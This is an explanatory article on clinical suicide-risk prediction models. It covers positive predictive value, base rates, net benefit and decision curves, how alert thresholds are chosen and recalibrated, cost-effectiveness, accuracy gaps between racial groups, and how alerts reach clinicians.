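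A cohort study follows a whole group of patients and counts how many have the outcome. In a case-control study, researchers choose people who had the outcome and compare them with people who did not, often in equal numbers. Their choice sets the base rate in the sample, so a PPV calculated from it can be many times higher than it would be in a clinic. In a 2017 study by Walsh and colleagues, for example, 63% of the sample had attempted suicide and the PPV was 80%, but the likelihood ratio was only 2.3. In a population where 2.1% harm themselves, a flag with that ratio would have a PPV of about 5%.

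Spittal and colleagues removed this distortion by applying the cohort studies' base rate to both designs, which is why the two PPVs for self-harm are almost the same. The correction does not change AUC or sensitivity, which are still much higher in the case-control studies. One likely reason is that the controls in some of these studies were easy to tell apart from the cases. A Turkish team compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers, whereas a clinic has to distinguish between patients who are all unwell.

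Most of the research also had methodological weaknesses. Spittal and colleagues rated three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 as unclear. Only 19 explained how they had dealt with missing data. The team left out another 48 studies that reported too little data to calculate accuracy.

They conclude that the models are no more accurate than the older questionnaires and rating scales, and are not accurate enough to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs, working on the risk factors that can be changed, and offering everyone aftercare that trials have shown to work.

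### The case for acting on a low PPV

This dispute predates the 2025 review. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) examined 64 models from 17 studies. Most of the models had a PPV below 1% for suicide deaths, which the paper suggested might rule out any practical use. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer et al., 2020) replied that PPV is the wrong test and that a model should be judged by its net benefit, which weighs the value of helping people who would otherwise die against the cost of intervening with everyone else who is flagged.

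They draw a comparison with statins, which doctors prescribe to middle-aged people with mildly raised cholesterol. The annual PPV in that case is 0.75%, and preventing one case of cardiovascular disease takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment. Health economists still consider statins worth their cost because the drugs are cheap and fairly safe. The same may be true of a safety plan and a few phone calls. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated that these would be cost-effective in US primary care at a PPV of only 0.8% for suicide attempts.

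The same reasoning rules out other responses, such as detention. If a hospital detained everyone flagged by a model with a PPV of 1%, it would detain 99 people who were not going to die by suicide for every one who was. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) accept this limit and defend low-PPV flags only for responses that carry little risk themselves.

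Kessler and colleagues also argue that critics should compare the models with what clinicians do now. They cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies in which clinicians' judgments at discharge predicted suicide little better than several facts already in the records. In another meta-analysis, of seven studies of patients treated for suicidal behavior, clinical assessments were only weakly associated with later suicide. Guidelines recommend that clinicians assess needs instead of risk. But a clinician who decides that a patient needs to be seen this week has already made a judgment about risk, and Kessler and colleagues think a more accurate estimate should inform that judgment.

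They also argue that the models find small groups in which many of the deaths occur. Kessler and colleagues trained and tested a model on 391,018 psychiatric hospitalizations of US veterans. The 5% of hospital stays with the highest scores accounted for 32% of suicides in the month after discharge and 22% of those within a year. In a 2018 study of mental health outpatients by Simon and colleagues, the top 5% accounted for 48% of suicides within 90 days, but the PPV was only about 0.3%, so roughly 997 of every 1,000 flags were not followed by a suicide in that time.

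A PPV can also be low partly because the forecast covers a short period. In the veterans' data, only 0.12% of patients in the top 5% died by suicide in their first week at home. If that rate continued for a year, it would amount to about six deaths per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.2 over the full 12 months after discharge. The first week is therefore an especially good time for a call or visit, even though the PPV is at its lowest then.

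Newer methods have improved sensitivity more than PPV. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* (2025) tested a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The top 5% of scores accounted for 45% of suicides within 180 days, and the top 10% for 79%. In Kessler's model, the top 10% accounted for 40% over about the same period. The transformer's PPV was 1.6% for the top 5% and 1.4% for the top 10%. If these results hold elsewhere, a service could identify most of the patients who will die by suicide in that period by flagging one discharged patient in ten, but nearly 99% of its flags would be false.

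### Where the two sides still disagree

Spittal and colleagues respond similarly to the arguments about cost and concentration. At a threshold that flags only the top 5%, most models miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die. Those people would not be offered extra care that might have helped them, and most of the people offered it may not need it.

This objection is strongest when only flagged patients get help. It is weaker when they get something beyond the care everyone receives, as in the trial that Stumbo and colleagues planned, where all patients should already get a questionnaire. Offering good aftercare to everyone instead is realistic for patients whom a hospital has just treated for self-harm, but far more expensive for all the outpatients of a large health system.

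The review does not calculate net benefit. It describes only two theoretical situations in which a flag would be accurate enough to be clinically useful, and in both the PPV is close to 80%. That might be a sensible requirement for admitting someone to hospital against their will, but there seems little reason to apply it to a phone call. The review also compares the models only with older risk scales, so it does not settle whether they are better than clinicians' unaided judgment.

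Other fixed standards have problems too. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) reports that an earlier review set targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A model that just met both would have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so a flag would raise a 2% risk to only about 3%.

A month after the review by Spittal and colleagues, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) concluded nearly the opposite in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, that general pessimism about suicide prediction is unjustified. They did find even more serious faults in the research, since only 14 of 167 models had been tested on outside data and every development study was at high risk of bias. But the median AUC in those outside tests was 0.81, similar to models in other areas of medicine, and they judged that five models performed well.

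The two teams were largely judging different things. Spittal and colleagues evaluated flags, which depend on a threshold. Seyedsalehi and colleagues tested whether risk scores ranked patients well and matched the rates later observed. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already argued that clinicians should see a probability and choose a cutoff to suit the response they are considering. Both teams also had a stake in the answer. Seena Fazel helped develop OxMIS, one of the five models and the predecessor of the OxMIS2 calculator. Greg Carter, one of Spittal's co-authors, led a guideline that advises against sorting patients by risk.

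Even the better models can be inaccurate for the patients they rank highest. Two of the five, which Simon and colleagues built to forecast suicide deaths, were tested on outside data. They overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for patients above the 99.5th percentile, the patients a very high threshold would flag. Showing clinicians the probability instead of the flag would still mislead them about these patients.

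The evidence supports using a flag as a reason to ask a patient about suicide and offer help, but not as grounds for coercion. Accuracy studies cannot show whether the offer does any good.

### Complex models against two questions

If the main use of a flag is to prompt a conversation, a much simpler tool might do nearly as well. The PHQ-2, which is the first two questions of the PHQ-9, asks how often the patient has recently felt depressed or lost interest in things, and doesn't mention suicide. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) compared the PHQ-2 total score with five kinds of statistical model, from logistic regression to a neural network, using a nationally representative survey that 3,078 veterans answered twice, a year apart.

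The two-question PHQ-2 had an AUC of about 0.80 for suicidal thoughts in the past year. Models using nine predictors that a clinic would normally have on hand had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83, so the weakest did slightly worse than the PHQ-2. With 32 predictors, the range was 0.85 to 0.88. Many participants had not given all the information the larger models needed, so those models could use only about 2,660 people, compared with more than 3,000 for the nine-predictor models.

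PPVs remained low, at 16% to 30% with nine predictors and 23% to 27% with 32, according to the journal's *Clinical Summary* of the study. At least 70% of flagged veterans had therefore not reported suicidal thoughts. The summary gives no PPV for the PHQ-2, which makes it hard to tell how many false flags the extra predictors would prevent. It recommends the PHQ-2 as a reasonable first step unless a service has the data systems and staff to support something more elaborate.

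Other research also suggests that complexity adds little. Shortreed and colleagues found that detailed information about the timing of diagnoses and treatment did not improve forecasts from health records. In the models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed, the median AUC was 0.82 whether researchers had considered few or many predictors relative to the number of cases. The veterans' survey measured only suicidal thoughts, so it is less relevant to forecasts of attempts or deaths. Two questions about mood may be a good guide to those thoughts but a poorer guide to who will later act on them. A questionnaire also works only if the patient fills it in, whereas a model based on health records can produce a score for everyone with a record.

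### When there is no flag

The *Clinical Summary* also advises using such models mainly to rule out risk, because 95% to 98% of the veterans they did not flag had reported no suicidal thoughts. Like accuracy, this figure, the negative predictive value, can be high just because the outcome is uncommon.

The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, is a better guide. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the odds for someone without a flag. Spittal and colleagues estimated it at 0.6 for suicide, so an unflagged patient from a group with a one-year risk of 0.7% would have a risk of about 0.4%. That is lower than average, but it does not justify skipping a question about suicide or discounting what the patient says.

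These small individual risks add up to many deaths. *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk* (Levis, Dimambro and colleagues, 2024) examines all 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018, using their scores in the month before death from REACH VET, the VA's forecasting model. Of these patients, 452 (9.4%) had scores in the top 1%. Another 2,149 scored below that but within roughly the top quarter, and the remaining 2,209 scored lower still.

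The model had still ranked patients usefully. The top 1% accounted for 9.4 times its proportionate share of the deaths, and the lower three quarters for about 0.6 times theirs. Almost half of the deaths came from that lower group because it was so large. At a stricter threshold, the model would have missed more of the people who died. Kessler and colleagues report that the top 0.1%, the group REACH VET was built to find, accounted for about 2% of VA suicides. These counts may slightly understate what the model can detect, since they leave out any patients whom the VA's extra care saved.

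The people the model ranked low were more often older and married, had more physical illness, and used mental health services less. Their records also had more gaps. A model that relies on recorded diagnoses and treatment cannot distinguish a patient who is well from one who has never told a doctor about feeling suicidal or who gets care elsewhere.

Clinicians often overlooked the same people as the model. VA staff can put their own high-risk flag on a patient's record, and they had flagged patients in the model's top group nine times as often as those in the middle group and 58 times as often as those in the lowest. Reviewers who see only the patients flagged by software cannot catch the ones it misses. Even clinicians who can flag anyone may not catch them, because they rely on much of the same information.

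### Accuracy by race and ethnicity

An overall AUC can hide large differences between groups of patients. In 2021, Coley and colleagues tested two models that predict suicide after mental health visits in seven US health systems. Both models ranked risk fairly well among White, Hispanic and Asian patients, but much worse among Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race or ethnicity.

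Later results are mixed. Shortreed and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between demographic groups, but their estimates for some groups were too imprecise to rule out a difference. Among the veterans Levis and colleagues studied, 10.1% of the White patients who died had been in the top 1% of scores, compared with 7.2% of Native American or Pacific Islander patients and 5.9% of Black patients. The gap by age was wider. Of the patients who died, 13.1% of those aged 18 to 34 had been in the top 1%, compared with 1.8% of those aged 75 or over. Critics have faulted the VA's model for overlooking women.

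These percentages are each group's sensitivity, and they can differ even when a model estimates everyone's risk correctly. If suicide is less common in one group, fewer of its members will score above a shared threshold, and the model will miss a larger share of the deaths among them. This probably explains part of the racial gap. In the data that Kessler and colleagues used, White veterans' odds of suicide after a psychiatric hospitalization were 2.4 to 4.2 times those of Black veterans, depending on the length of follow-up.

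The gap could also arise because doctors diagnose depression less often in Black patients or because those patients get less mental health care, in which case the model would be underestimating their risk. To tell an underestimate from a real difference in base rates, researchers would have to compare predicted and actual suicide rates within each group, which they cannot do with a sample only of people who died. Better data could correct an underestimate, but if the base rates differ, the question is whether everyone should have the same threshold.

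One later study raises particular concern about flagging Native American patients. Haroz and colleagues (2024) tested a model on 16,835 patients of an American Indian health service in the southwestern United States, and Spittal and colleagues included the results in their collection. Within 90 days, 1.9% of all the patients had harmed themselves, compared with 2.5% of those flagged. The likelihood ratio was 1.3, meaning that a flag raised the odds of self-harm by only about 30%. Data from one service can't show whether the population, the records or the model caused this, but a clinic that assumed the usual tenfold increase in odds would have greatly overestimated the risk to flagged patients.

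## How is the alert threshold chosen?

People usually choose the threshold in one of five ways. They can flag as many patients as staff have time to see, pick a fixed predicted probability, apply a statistical rule called the Youden index, weigh the harm of false alarms against the benefit of correct flags, or set several thresholds with a different response at each. Every method involves a judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more person at risk, though in most the judgment is unstated. There is no standard threshold. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* noted that researchers had not agreed on where to set thresholds, and put its own at visible bends in the curve of sensitivity against false positives.

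### As many patients as staff can see

A service can start from its working hours. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for follow-up and spends half an hour on each flagged patient. It can see 40 people, so if 800 patients attend each week, it flags the 5% with the highest scores:

share flagged = staff hours ÷ (hours per flag × number of patients).

This keeps the workload predictable, and it requires only that the model rank patients well, even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

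Using this method means assuming that the number of patients staff have time to contact matches the number who need it, although capacity has no connection to need. If a local crisis doubled the number of suicidal patients, the team would still contact 40 people, and the score needed for a flag would rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Flagging a very small share of patients, such as the top 0.1% in the VA's program, also misses nearly everyone who will die by suicide, but flagging a larger share can easily overwhelm a team. In the statewide Maryland records used in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2025), flagging the top 10% would mean following up about 95,000 people.

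### A fixed predicted probability

Vanderbilt's alerts used a threshold of 2% predicted risk, and the first version of the OxMIS calculator sorted patients at 1% for research purposes. With a fixed probability threshold, a flag depends on the patient's own estimated risk and not on who else came to the clinic that week. But the workload varies with the risk of the clinic's patients. A 2% threshold might flag one patient in 30 at a general clinic and one in five at a clinic for people who have recently attempted suicide.

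The method assumes that the model is well calibrated near the threshold, which researchers can test against outcomes. It also assumes that 2% is the right point at which to begin the response. That is a judgment about the response, and readers can't tell from a round number how anyone chose it.

### The Youden index

The Youden index is sensitivity + specificity − 1, and the rule is to choose the threshold that maximizes it. The hypothetical model from the first section used a strict threshold to screen 10,000 patients, 100 of whom would attempt suicide. Suppose a more lenient threshold would find 80 of those 100 but produce four times as many false flags.

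| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 50 | 80 |
| False flags | 495 | 1,980 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| PPV | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Youden index | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The lenient threshold is better by this measure. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity, which is one person here, the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, which is 99 people. It therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as 99 false alarms. If only one patient in 1,000 were going to attempt suicide, the ratio would be 999 to 1. The base rate determines this ratio, so it stays the same whether the response is a phone call or an involuntary admission.

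Picking the threshold that looks best in one dataset also carries a risk that it will do worse on new patients. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, chose their threshold from the training data, though not with the Youden index. They studied 602 young people with depression in China and predicted suicide attempts within 30 days of treatment. In the 421 patients used for training, the attempt rate rose from 4.8% in the second-highest tenth of scores to 42.9% in the highest, so they put the threshold between the two. Among the other 181 patients, the rate above that threshold was only 20%.

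The highest tenth contained 18 of the 21 attempts in the training data, but the same threshold caught only three of the nine in the test data. With so few attempts, some of the drop could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept that is not ready for clinics.

### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

The fourth method begins with the consequences of a flag. Suppose a patient's risk is *p*. Flagging the patient brings a benefit *B* if they would otherwise have attempted suicide, and a harm *H* if they would not. On average, the flag gains *p* × *B* and costs (1 − *p*) × *H*. These are equal when

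*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *H* ÷ *B*.

The value of *p* that satisfies this equation is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a flag is worthwhile. A service that considers a missed case 49 times as bad as a false alarm has a ratio of 1 to 49, which gives a threshold of 2%. Anyone who adopts a 2% threshold for other reasons is accepting the same ratio. A 50% threshold would treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would want when the response to a flag is a phone call. If the model is well calibrated, the service can flag everyone whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold.

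Net benefit uses the same ratio to compare thresholds, or to compare two models. For *n* patients,

net benefit = (correct flags ÷ *n*) − (false flags ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

The table shows the results for the hypothetical model, multiplied by 10,000. A net benefit of 60 means the flags are worth as much as finding 60 patients and raising no false alarms.

| Threshold probability | False alarms as bad as one missed case | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold | Flag everyone |
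|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 499 | 49 | 76 | 80 |
| 1% | 99 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 40 | 40 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 24 | −24 | −421 |

At 1%, the lenient threshold's 1,980 false flags count as 1,980 ÷ 99 = 20 missed cases, so it scores 80 − 20 = 60. The strict threshold scores 50 − 5 = 45, so the lenient one is better. At 5%, each false flag counts about five times as much. The lenient threshold now scores 80 − 104 = −24, which is worse than switching the system off. The strict threshold still does some good, with a score of 50 − 26 = 24.

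The two thresholds have equal net benefit at a threshold probability of about 2%, because moving from strict to lenient finds 30 more people and adds 1,485 false flags, roughly 50 for each additional person found. The lenient threshold is better than the strict one only for someone who would accept more than about 50 false flags to find one more person. Net benefit is positive whenever PPV is higher than the threshold probability, but PPV alone is not enough to determine which threshold is better. At a threshold probability of 3%, the lenient threshold, with its PPV of 3.9%, has a net benefit of 19, while the strict threshold has a net benefit of 35.

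The last column matters because software is pointless if asking everyone would do more good. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model that predicted self-harm or suicide within 30 days among people receiving opioid agonist treatment, a prescribed medicine such as methadone that replaces heroin or a similar drug. At threshold probabilities up to 0.06%, the model did no better than screening everyone. Above that, its net benefit was higher, and at 0.15% it identified 69% of the people who harmed themselves or died by suicide. Using a threshold of 0.15% means accepting 666 false alarms for each case found, so it could only suit a very mild response, such as an extra question at the next appointment.

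Some researchers use another formula that also gives misses and false alarms different weights. F-beta extends the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × correct flags ÷ [(1 + β²) × correct flags + β² × missed cases + false flags].

With a β of 10, the Fβ formula counts each missed case as much as 100 false flags, although Kitchen and colleagues describe this setting as valuing sensitivity ten times as much as precision. With this weighting, the best threshold for their more precise models generally moved from the top 0.1% of scores to the top 1%.

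All of these calculations assume that a correct flag has some value. If follow-up calls prevent one in six of the attempts that flagged patients would otherwise make, *B* is a sixth of the value of preventing an attempt, and if they prevent none, *B* is zero and no threshold does any good. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may show an intervention is not worthwhile for any patient.

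### The trade-off in veterans' records

Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) tested the transformer model for veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals on 126,800 hospital stays and reported its results at three thresholds in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures for suicide within 180 days.

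| Share flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | Correct flags per 10,000 stays | Added flags for each added correct one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 45% | 1.6% | 8 | 61 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.4% | 14 | 82 |
| 20% | 91% | 0.8% | 16 | about 500 |

Flagging the top 10% instead of the top 5% nearly doubles the number of correct flags and adds a modest number of false ones. Going from 10% to 20% adds 1,000 flags, of which only about two are correct. The newly flagged patients have a risk of about 0.2%, hardly more than the average for all stays. The PPV at 20% is still 0.8% because it includes the higher-risk patients already flagged at 10%. A service with a threshold probability of 0.5% or 1% would stop at the top 10%.

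These figures conflict with the AUC of 0.64 that Yang and colleagues report for the same model. A model with the sensitivities in the table must have an AUC of at least 0.83, however badly it ranks the remaining patients. One of the two results must be wrong or describe something else. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the table is better used to illustrate the method than to judge what such a model can do.

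### How accurate a model must be to justify its cost

Health economists measure harm and benefit in money and years of healthy life. In 2021, Ross and colleagues simulated a population of US primary care patients to find how accurate a model would have to be. Every flagged patient received a $76 assessment and was then offered either a safety plan with follow-up calls or cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). The team considered a program cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health or the equivalent).

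| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

Three published models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at that specificity. All three were accurate enough to target the calls, and one was accurate enough to target CBT. The expected gains were small. A model with a sensitivity of 25% would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 deaths per 100,000 people per year if it were used to target the calls, and to 13.8 if it were used to target CBT.

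Halving or doubling the population's risk barely changed the PPV needed for the calls, which stayed between 0.77% and 0.81%. That fits the threshold equation, which uses the flagged person's risk rather than the average risk. The assumed effect of the response mattered far more. Halving it raised the required sensitivity to 34% for the calls and 74% for CBT. A stricter limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year raised the required sensitivity for the calls to 57%.

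The required PPVs are averages over everyone flagged, so they are easy to misuse as thresholds for individual patients. In the simulated population, the 1% at highest risk had a 15% chance of attempting suicide within a year, compared with about 1.4% for the next 4% and about 0.2% for the 5% after them. A few patients at very high risk can make a program cost-effective overall even if calling the patients just above the threshold is not worth the cost.

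The largest uncertainty is whether the responses would work. Most of the evidence on the calls and the therapy came from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. In 2021 there was no such evidence for outpatients whom a health system had identified and approached, so Ross and colleagues called large-scale use premature. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), a trial in four health systems found that offering care management to outpatients with suicidal thoughts did not reduce self-harm, and that offering a brief skills training program increased it. Neither program was identical to the responses in the simulation, but the 0.8% figure holds only if the calls prevent attempts among the people the software flags, and the trial makes that less certain.

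A later analysis was more favorable to OxMIS in England. Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, compared using the calculator at a 1% threshold with clinicians' unaided judgment and estimated that it would save £599 per patient over a year. The estimated saving was £250 when clinicians used it after making their own assessment. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite the study, which Fazel co-authored, as evidence that such tools can save money.

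Most of the £599 comes from a single assumption. Botchway and colleagues assumed that clinicians working without the calculator would give intensive follow-up, at £1,615 each, to half of all patients, and that the calculator would reduce this to a quarter. That alone saves about £400. The small gain in health comes almost entirely from the same assumption, because treating fewer people causes fewer side effects, which the model counts as a loss. On the study's inputs, intensive follow-up would reach about 43 of the 80 people in every 10,000 who would otherwise die by suicide, compared with 40 if clinicians chose half the patients at random. The analysis supports using OxMIS to spare low-risk patients unneeded treatment, provided that clinicians now treat as many of them as the model assumes.

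### Several thresholds, several responses

If one threshold fits one response, a service with several responses needs several thresholds. For example, *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* set two thresholds in advance for the risk that a patient's illness would not respond to standard drugs. A 10% risk would justify closer monitoring, and a 50% risk would justify starting clozapine, a drug with rare but serious dangers. These thresholds imply that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms when the response is monitoring, but only as bad as one when the response is clozapine.

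A clinic could do the same with suicide risk by asking extra questions of patients above 0.5%, offering a safety plan and calls above 2%, and arranging an urgent appointment above 8%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the clinic would need to justify each one. The method assumes that the model is accurate at every threshold. This is hardest to achieve at the highest threshold, where training data include few patients and models often overestimate risk. The method also assumes that the stronger response does more good than the milder one for patients at higher risk.

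The second assumption affects the upper thresholds. Ross and colleagues compared CBT with no response, but a clinic that already makes follow-up calls should compare CBT with those calls. CBT would prevent more attempts but cost roughly ten times as much. A rough calculation from the study's inputs suggests that flagged patients would need an average risk of about 2.2% a year, instead of 1.7%, to justify CBT over the calls.

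### From a threshold to a week's work

Clinicians experience a threshold as a number of interruptions. The basic calculation is

alerts per week = patients seen per week × share flagged.

In the hypothetical example, a therapist who sees 25 patients a week would get 1.4 alerts a week at the strict threshold and 5.2 at the lenient one. If each alert takes 15 minutes, that is about 20 minutes a week or nearly 80. The therapist would get a correct alert about once every eight weeks at the strict threshold and once every five weeks at the lenient one.

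When the classifier predicts suicide deaths instead of attempts, correct alerts are so rare that clinicians cannot learn from experience whether the alerts are any good. At the PPV of about 0.3% from the study by Simon and colleagues, the same therapist, getting an alert or so each week, could work for five years before one correctly predicted a death.

Stumbo and colleagues give enough information to estimate the load on whole clinics in the three health systems of their planned trial. The last column is based on three assumptions: the model flags 5% of patients (the upper end of what the planners expected), each flagged patient causes one alert a year, and clinics open 50 weeks a year.

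| Health system | Clinics | Patients per year | Alerts per clinic per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kaiser Permanente Northwest | 10 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Henry Ford Health | 4 | 60,000 | 15 |
| HealthPartners | 39 | 58,000 | 1.5 |

The same threshold could therefore produce ten times as many alerts at one system's clinics as at another's, although the larger clinics presumably have more staff to share them. The actual numbers would be higher because many patients visit more than once and could trigger an alert each time, unless the software suppressed repeats.

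Researchers seldom report how many alerts a threshold would create for clinicians. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) found five studies of models that use adolescents' health records, and none examined the number of alerts or chose a threshold to suit clinicians' work. No clinic was using any of the five models, so there were no alerts to count, and a review this small cannot rule out that researchers have counted them elsewhere. But the researchers could have estimated the number from their existing figures. One model for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospitals had a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 76% and a PPV of 6%, so it would flag about one patient in four.

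Al-Juhani and colleagues suggest reporting every model's performance at a fixed alert rate, such as one patient in 20. They also mention limiting the number of alerts per shift, as hospitals have done for sepsis. A limit protects staff, but a patient may go unflagged because they arrived late in the day. If the response can wait until the next morning, ranking all of the day's patients together avoids this problem.

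### When to set the threshold again

A threshold that suits one clinic can be badly wrong at another, or at the same clinic a few years later. Suppose a model comes from a population in which 2% of patients attempt suicide, and a clinic uses it where only 1% do. If nothing else differs, the model overestimates everyone's risk, and a patient with a predicted risk of 2% has a real risk of about 1%. The clinic would be accepting twice as many false alarms per correct flag as it intended. It can correct the probabilities by converting them to odds:

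corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of the outcome at the clinic ÷ odds in the training data).

The same problem arises when developers change the mix of patients on purpose. Many train models on roughly equal numbers of people who died by suicide and people who did not, because deaths may otherwise be too rare in the data for a model to learn from. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, measured how this affects a threshold. They trained models on Maryland hospital records with different numbers of living patients for each suicide, then tested them on data with the full ratio of 436 to 1. The threshold was always a predicted probability of 50%.

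| Living patients per suicide in training | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | 79% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 48% | 7.6% |
| 436 | 0.91 | 14% | 71% |

The models ranked patients almost equally well, but the same threshold gave completely different results. By the formula above, a predicted 50% from the model trained on equal numbers corresponds to a real risk of about 0.2%. Ordinary clinics should not expect the 71% in the last row, because suicides were about 16 times as common in these data as in the general population. The models were also much worse at combining precision with sensitivity for people under 18, so a threshold that suited adults would not necessarily suit them.

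Changes in record-keeping have similar effects even when the patients stay the same. If a hospital starts asking everyone about suicidal thoughts, its records will include more of them, raising scores and producing more alerts although nobody is in greater danger. New diagnosis codes could instead lower scores and reduce alerts. Al-Juhani and colleagues found that none of the five adolescent studies explained how anyone would monitor or update the model once it was in use. At a minimum, a service could count its alerts each month and regularly check whether patients near the threshold have the outcome about as often as the model predicts.

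An effective alert system can make its model's predictions seem too high, because flagged patients get help and fewer of them attempt suicide. If developers then retrain the model on the new records, the model may start giving low scores to the patients who benefit from a flag, so developers need to account for who received extra care.

The threshold should change when the response changes, even if the model and the patients stay the same. It should fall if the service finds a more effective treatment or a cheaper way to deliver it. It should rise if the response becomes more intrusive, for example if staff start sending the police when a patient does not answer the phone. If half the follow-up team leaves, the threshold probability does not change much, but staff can no longer reach everyone above it. The service then has to use a higher threshold, and the number of patients between the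 two thresholds is the number who should get a response but won't.

Coley and colleagues noted that models built on health records may be less accurate for people with poorer access to care (Psychiatric News, 2021). A shared threshold treats people at equal risk equally if the probabilities are accurate for everyone. But if a model underestimates one group's risk by half, a 2% threshold flags people in that group only when their real risk reaches 4%. Correcting the group's probabilities would solve this problem, but no threshold can fix the poor ranking of patients by risk that Coley and colleagues found in some groups.

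### Who should set the cost ratio

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. This is a value judgment that a developer's statistical expertise does not settle. An unneeded flag can cause a patient worry or stigma, take up a clinician's time, and leave a health system paying for follow-up. In their 2025 paper, Kitchen and colleagues note that cost means different things to different parties and recommend basing the choice of model on concrete effects such as lives saved, patients screened or dollars spent. Even a purely economic answer depends on whose costs are counted. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 25%, the calls cost $107,000 per quality-adjusted life year when the analysis counted only health care spending, and $57,000 when it included lost work.

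To choose a threshold, planners can ask how many extra patients staff should call in order to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide, given what is known about whether the calls help. Some people will feel that no number of false alarms could outweigh a life. Taken literally, this means setting the threshold at zero and contacting everyone, which makes the model unnecessary. It also overstates what a flag achieves, since most responses prevent only some of the attempts that would otherwise happen.

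The people in that meeting should include patients, the clinicians who will receive the alerts, and the managers who control the budget. They don't have to agree on exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Analysts can plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, a method called decision curve analysis, to see whether the disagreement affects the choice of alert threshold. For example, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* chose a range of 5% to 20%, which was above the usual rate of bleeding but below the level at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. In the hypothetical example of 10,000 patients, anyone who thinks a missed case is as bad as 50 to 400 false alarms should prefer the lenient threshold to both the strict one and flagging everyone.

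The group's decision determines which patients trigger an alert, but it doesn't have to determine what happens to each of them next. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that clinicians and patients differ in how they weigh the two kinds of error, and that circumstances also matter. For example, a patient with close family support might reasonably have a higher threshold for hospital admission than one who lives alone. The alert threshold has to be the same for everyone because staff set it before they meet the patient. Once they are talking, the clinician and patient can weigh the next step for themselves.

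## How should an alert reach a clinician?

A pop-up on the clinician's screen prompts far more conversations about suicide than an icon in the patient's chart. In a randomized trial in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, clinicians decided to assess 42% of flagged patients when a pop-up appeared and 4% when there was only an icon. The trial was much too small to show whether the extra conversations prevented any suicide attempts. Pop-ups may also lose their effect when clinicians see many of them.

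### Running the model in silence

Before sending any alerts, Vanderbilt ran its suicide-risk model silently, scoring patients as they registered for visits but not showing clinicians the scores. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients between June 2019 and April 2020. A silent run can expose a bad model before it affects care. It also measures accuracy before responses to alerts can affect the results.

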